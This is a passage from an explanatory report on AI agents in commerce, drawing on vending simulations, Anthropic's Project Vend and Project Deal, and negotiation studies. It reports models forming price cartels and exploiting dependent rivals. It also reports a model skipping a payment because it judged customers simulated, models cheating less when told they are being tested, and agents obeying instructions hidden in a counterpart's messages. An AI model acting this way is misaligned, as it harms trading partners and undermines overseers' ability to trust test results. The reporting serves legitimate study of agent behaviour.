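Andon Labs recognised the problem with Fable 5 and ran more simulations. In a separate set of business games, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

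Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. If the six cartel games had been distributed at random among the ten, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance that all four of Opus 5.5's games were free of cartels. However, the two models faced different rivals, and GPT-5.6 Sol readily proposed price floors to Opus 5.

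The evidence on dependence is thinner. For Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, it is mainly one striking episode each, which Andon Labs picked from thousands of messages. Like Kimi-K2's ultimatum to Italy, these episodes show that a model can find such a tactic without instructions, but not how often it does so or whether a later model without a published episode has stopped using such tactics. Andon Labs cautioned against reading too much into one evaluation.

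Anthropic called Andon Labs' assessment "a valuable primary source of evidence", partly because its own tests of long competition between several agents were still limited. It regretted being unable to give Andon Labs the final version of Mythos Preview, which Andon Labs had therefore not tested in the Arena. The final model behaved somewhat better towards others in other internal tests, and Anthropic expected this improvement to carry over to the Arena "to at least a modest degree". Petersson told Sources that Anthropic had taken the findings seriously.

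### Models that know they are in a simulation

Many of the models suspect or know that the business isn't real, which could make them behave worse than they would in a real shop. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who would never cheat a real shopkeeper may still bankrupt another player in a board game, and a model that makes the same distinction isn't necessarily dangerous.

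Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion, and in one case declined to fix prices because it was "risky and probably against the rules". According to Andon Labs, when this model refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so more from fear of the consequences than on principle. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If a model behaves well because it fears a penalty in the test, it may behave worse where it expects none.

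An experiment on a different task shows that the second effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it involved no bargaining, but the same design would suit the Arena. Adding a similar line to half of the games would show whether awareness of being tested makes models treat a rival short of stock better or worse.

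*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether this awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

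Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", because the consequences may be real. By that standard, Fable 5's excuse that its customers were simulated fails even if they were. The standard also makes sense because, as agents do more real business by email, a real supplier's message may look much like a simulated one, and a model that guesses wrong could harm someone.

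Suspicion hurts the model too. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th in the single-player ranking. A model this wary of its suppliers would probably be hard to make dependent on one of them, but it would also miss many honest deals.

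## How far the results carry over to real trade

The agents that pressed dependent partners hardest did so in games, mostly against other machines, and often under instructions to win. A company that wants an agent to buy its supplies would need to know whether agents treat people the way they treat programs, whether conduct in a game predicts conduct when real goods change hands, and whether an agent with ordinary instructions to help its owner would press a weak partner as hard as one told to beat its rivals. A few trials with real goods, and some studies modelled closely on real trade, give partial answers.

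### A shop that gave its stock away

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that an AI agent ran for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Andon Labs, which also runs the vending simulations, restocked the shop and played the wholesaler. Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who paid real money.

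Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It priced other metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. The shop lost money overall.

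Few of these customers depended on the shop. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, so it had little chance to exploit anyone's lack of alternatives. Still, an agent that ignores a customer's offer worth about $85 in profit seems unlikely to look for customers who can't refuse.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had an AI manager called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on. Anthropic doubts that Cash deserves the credit, because Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Requiring Claudius to research prices and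 delivery times before quoting them helped more. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

The rule tended to raise prices by making Claudius do its research, which made it a more competent shopkeeper. The rule did not lead Claudius to seek out and exploit customers who had nowhere else to go.

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that nearly 70 journalists joined the chat and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and later with forged notes of a board meeting. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

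Other evidence suggests that agents trained or tested on machines have more trouble with people. The hard-bargaining agents of 2017 did very well against a simulated partner, but people walked away from them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a study by Kirshner and colleagues (2026) in which language models were more inclined than people to reach an agreement, which could leave the models with a smaller share. GPT-5's good result against business students on price shows that newer models can compete with people. But the students, the journalists and the office workers could all refuse a bad deal and lose little. Experiments between machines may overstate what an agent can extract from people like these, and neither kind of experiment reveals much about people who badly need the deal.

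### Agents trading their owners' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

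Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the runs, including the one that led to real exchanges. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The deals in those two runs were not carried out, so nobody sold a real object for too little because of a weaker agent, but the deals show what would have happened.

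The researchers compared prices for the 161 items that sold in more than one run. As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so people represented by the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

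The bike's buyer also sounded desperate. An employee called Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it advertised for any bike at all as "This Weary Cowboy's Last Hope", saying it had up to $100 to spend. In one of the markets where Opus represented everyone, the seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65. An agent intent on exploiting dependence would probably have started closer to $100. But this was a single sale, the seller's agent may have taken the pleading as a joke, and its owner may have suggested the price beforehand.

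Researchers could use the market's records to properly test whether agents held out for more when a buyer had no other seller, because some items had several sellers and others probably had only one.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books that employees in six offices had brought in. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short of the best possible result mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. The participants were again colleagues swapping things they could easily do without, so the two projects show that skill affects the terms of real trades but don't show how dependence affects them.

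### Supply contracts and the price of a weaker agent

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a contract closer to ordinary business. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40. The two sides exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

The table shows the seller's share of the gain when the two sides used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5-mini.

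| Seller's agent | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.7% | 58.1% |

A seller with the weaker agent gave up 14.4 percentage points against a GPT-5.2 buyer. A buyer with the weaker agent gave up only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller, but 10.4 against a GPT-5-mini seller. The stronger model did better as a seller partly because it held out longer.

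More capable models did not always get better terms. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the gain when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. When the older GPT-4o-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, in 36.2% of cases one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, although the prompt told both to refuse such contracts. The flagships never did this when negotiating with copies of themselves. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which studies agents that buy and sell for consumers, also warns of erratic behaviour that costs the agents' owners money.

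Neither party could trade with anyone else, so the study doesn't show what a party with fewer alternatives would lose. It did vary how much a party lost by waiting, which is similar. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10% for a patient party and by 60% for a very impatient one. An impatient party therefore loses more by refusing an offer, even if a deal remains possible in a later round.

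In theory, a very impatient buyer should get about 13% of the gain when facing a patient seller, and a patient buyer about 91% when facing a very impatient seller. Buyers played by the models got 40.2% and 70.9%. Changing which side was impatient therefore moved the split by about 31 points instead of 78. Impatience reduced the models' share less than half as much as theory predicts, much as Anbarci and Feltovich's human subjects underreacted to no-deal payoffs. Both sides knew who was impatient, so either side could have caused the shift.

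Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart negotiates small contracts with thousands of suppliers through agents from the company Pactum, and Boeing and BP use other firms' services to manage procurement negotiations. But its evidence for these uses is mostly the AI vendors' own web pages, which are a poor guide to how suppliers fare.

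Dependence could matter a great deal in real trade. A small firm that loses Walmart as a customer may lose much of its revenue, while the loss of one small supplier would hardly affect Walmart. A useful field study would compare the terms that agents got from suppliers that had many other large customers with those they got from suppliers that had few.

### A personal agent at the refund desk

An agent can also represent the weaker side. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents that negotiate for individuals, mostly against institutions such as insurers, landlords and refund desks. The agent is given the worst terms its owner would accept and must ask the owner before agreeing to anything in a range just above that limit. It can share evidence, such as a receipt, or escalate the dispute.

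Liu built the exploitation in by writing fixed rules for the opponent, so the results show what a disclosure would cost against someone who knew how to use it. If the agent reveals its owner's limit, the opponent offers exactly that. If it reveals a deadline, eagerness or a lack of alternatives, the opponent concedes at most half of the amount above the limit.

Suppose a customer would accept a refund of $100 and the best a faithful agent could get is $200. At the study's average scores, a carefully written rule-based agent would get about $170. With one added sentence stating that $100 limit, the same agent would get $100. Admitting to having no alternative would cap the refund at about $150.

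The 17 open-weight language models in the test often made the more expensive of these mistakes. Depending on the model, they disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and a strategic weakness in 0% to 13%. One agent asked for $165 but got $145 after adding that its client would complain to the authorities if the offer didn't reach that amount. The best model's average score corresponds to a refund of about $132 in the invented example.

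Sometimes the institution *stonewalled* by claiming that its offer was final and that no appeal existed, although one did. Agents appealed in 56% of these cases. Across all stonewalling cases, agents both represented their owners faithfully and reached the right outcome 29% of the time, down from 38% with a cooperative opponent. If an agent believes there is no appeal, its owner is as badly placed as if there were none.

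Real opponents may be less ruthless for now. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know about, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues found. But a company could write much the same rules into its refund software without training a model.

### Instructions to win and instructions to help

In the vending simulations, models had to outperform their rivals or face shutdown, and some exploited a rival's need for stock. Claudius, which had the milder goal of making a profit, gave goods away. But Claudius also used older models and dealt with human customers, so its milder instructions may not explain the difference.

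In Project Deal, participants chose the instructions themselves. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another asked for hard bargaining and very low opening offers. Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Project Swap repeated its markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did.

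Prompts had far more influence in the supply-chain study. The experimental conditions explained part of the variation in the split, and 90% of that part came from how patient the prompts said each side was. These prompts told the agents what a delay would cost, whereas "negotiate hard" mainly sets a tone. If that explains the difference, telling an agent that a supplier has no other customer may change its demands more than telling it to be tough. An owner might do this without meaning to, by forwarding an email in which the supplier mentions its troubles.

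An instruction to help also doesn't specify whom to help. Claudius had an owner who wanted profits, but customers kept asking it for favours. In Liu's tests, agents followed an instruction hidden in the other side's message in 5% to 57% of the cases where one appeared, depending on the model. Developers will try to correct these faults, but an agent that reliably serves its owner has more reason to charge a dependent partner as much as it can. Some of the gentleness in Project Vend came from confusion about whose side the agent was on, so it may not last once that confusion is corrected.

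### What markets change

The experiments fix several conditions that vary in real markets, most obviously what each side knows. Diplomacy players can all see who is weak, and the supply-chain prompts stated each side's patience. In a market, a seller usually has to guess what a buyer could get elsewhere, which makes exploiting dependence harder. Agents remove some of this protection when they disclose limits and deadlines. A large buyer that negotiates with thousands of suppliers could also learn which kinds of firm give in.

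Owners of weak businesses can use agents to hide their dependence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that the patience an owner writes into a prompt need not match the real cost of waiting. An agent that doesn't know its owner is short of cash can't reveal it, but it may reject a poor offer that the owner badly needed to accept.

Traders who are free to leave are generally harder to exploit, and competition can get them better terms. In Project Deal, one agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60 and got $65 because several buyers wanted it. Many real markets have less competition, and leaving a supplier can mean retraining staff or breaking a contract. An alternative also helps only if the agent looks for it. If an agent looks at three offers, its customer has three to choose from, even if a hundred businesses would have served them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from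 Microsoft in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, is designed to test how the number of search results an agent considers affects customers.

Researchers can use the same environment to test whether persuasion, fake credentials and hidden instructions work better when few businesses compete. If they do, customers with the fewest alternatives would be the most exposed to deception as well as to high prices.

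Reputation should restrain harsh bargainers, since future partners can avoid them. The participant who didn't want to seem like a haggler was worried because the other traders were coworkers. But a partner with no alternative has to deal with a company whatever the company's reputation. That partner is protected only if other customers, who can leave, find out how the company treats it and object. Haiku's owners in Project Deal did not realise that they had done worse, and people who don't know they got poor terms won't warn anyone.

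Repeated dealing can protect a weak partner or make it easier to exploit. It gives the victim a chance to retaliate, as the sanctioning agents did against deviators in Diplomacy, and it gives a buyer a reason to keep a useful supplier in business. But it also gives an agent time to learn how much a partner will tolerate, or to make the partner dependent, as happened in the vending simulations. Retaliation also requires a good memory. Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes and was offering them again within days, so it would have struggled to keep up retaliation against a partner.

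In real trade, exploiting a weak partner can be illegal, a risk that the games leave out. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair prices or trading conditions. French law also forbids a company from abusing a trading partner's economic dependence if this is likely to harm competition. United States antitrust law is more permissive and generally allows even a monopolist to charge high prices if it gained and kept its position lawfully. None of these rules would normally stop an ordinary garage from charging more because a driver has broken down nearby. The law may even encourage agents to exploit a partner's weakness where this is legal, because the American rules that Liu turned into tests require an agent to act loyally for its principal.

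Agents also have to notice when a law applies. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to lock in a price for onions months in advance without checking whether this was legal. Cash cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
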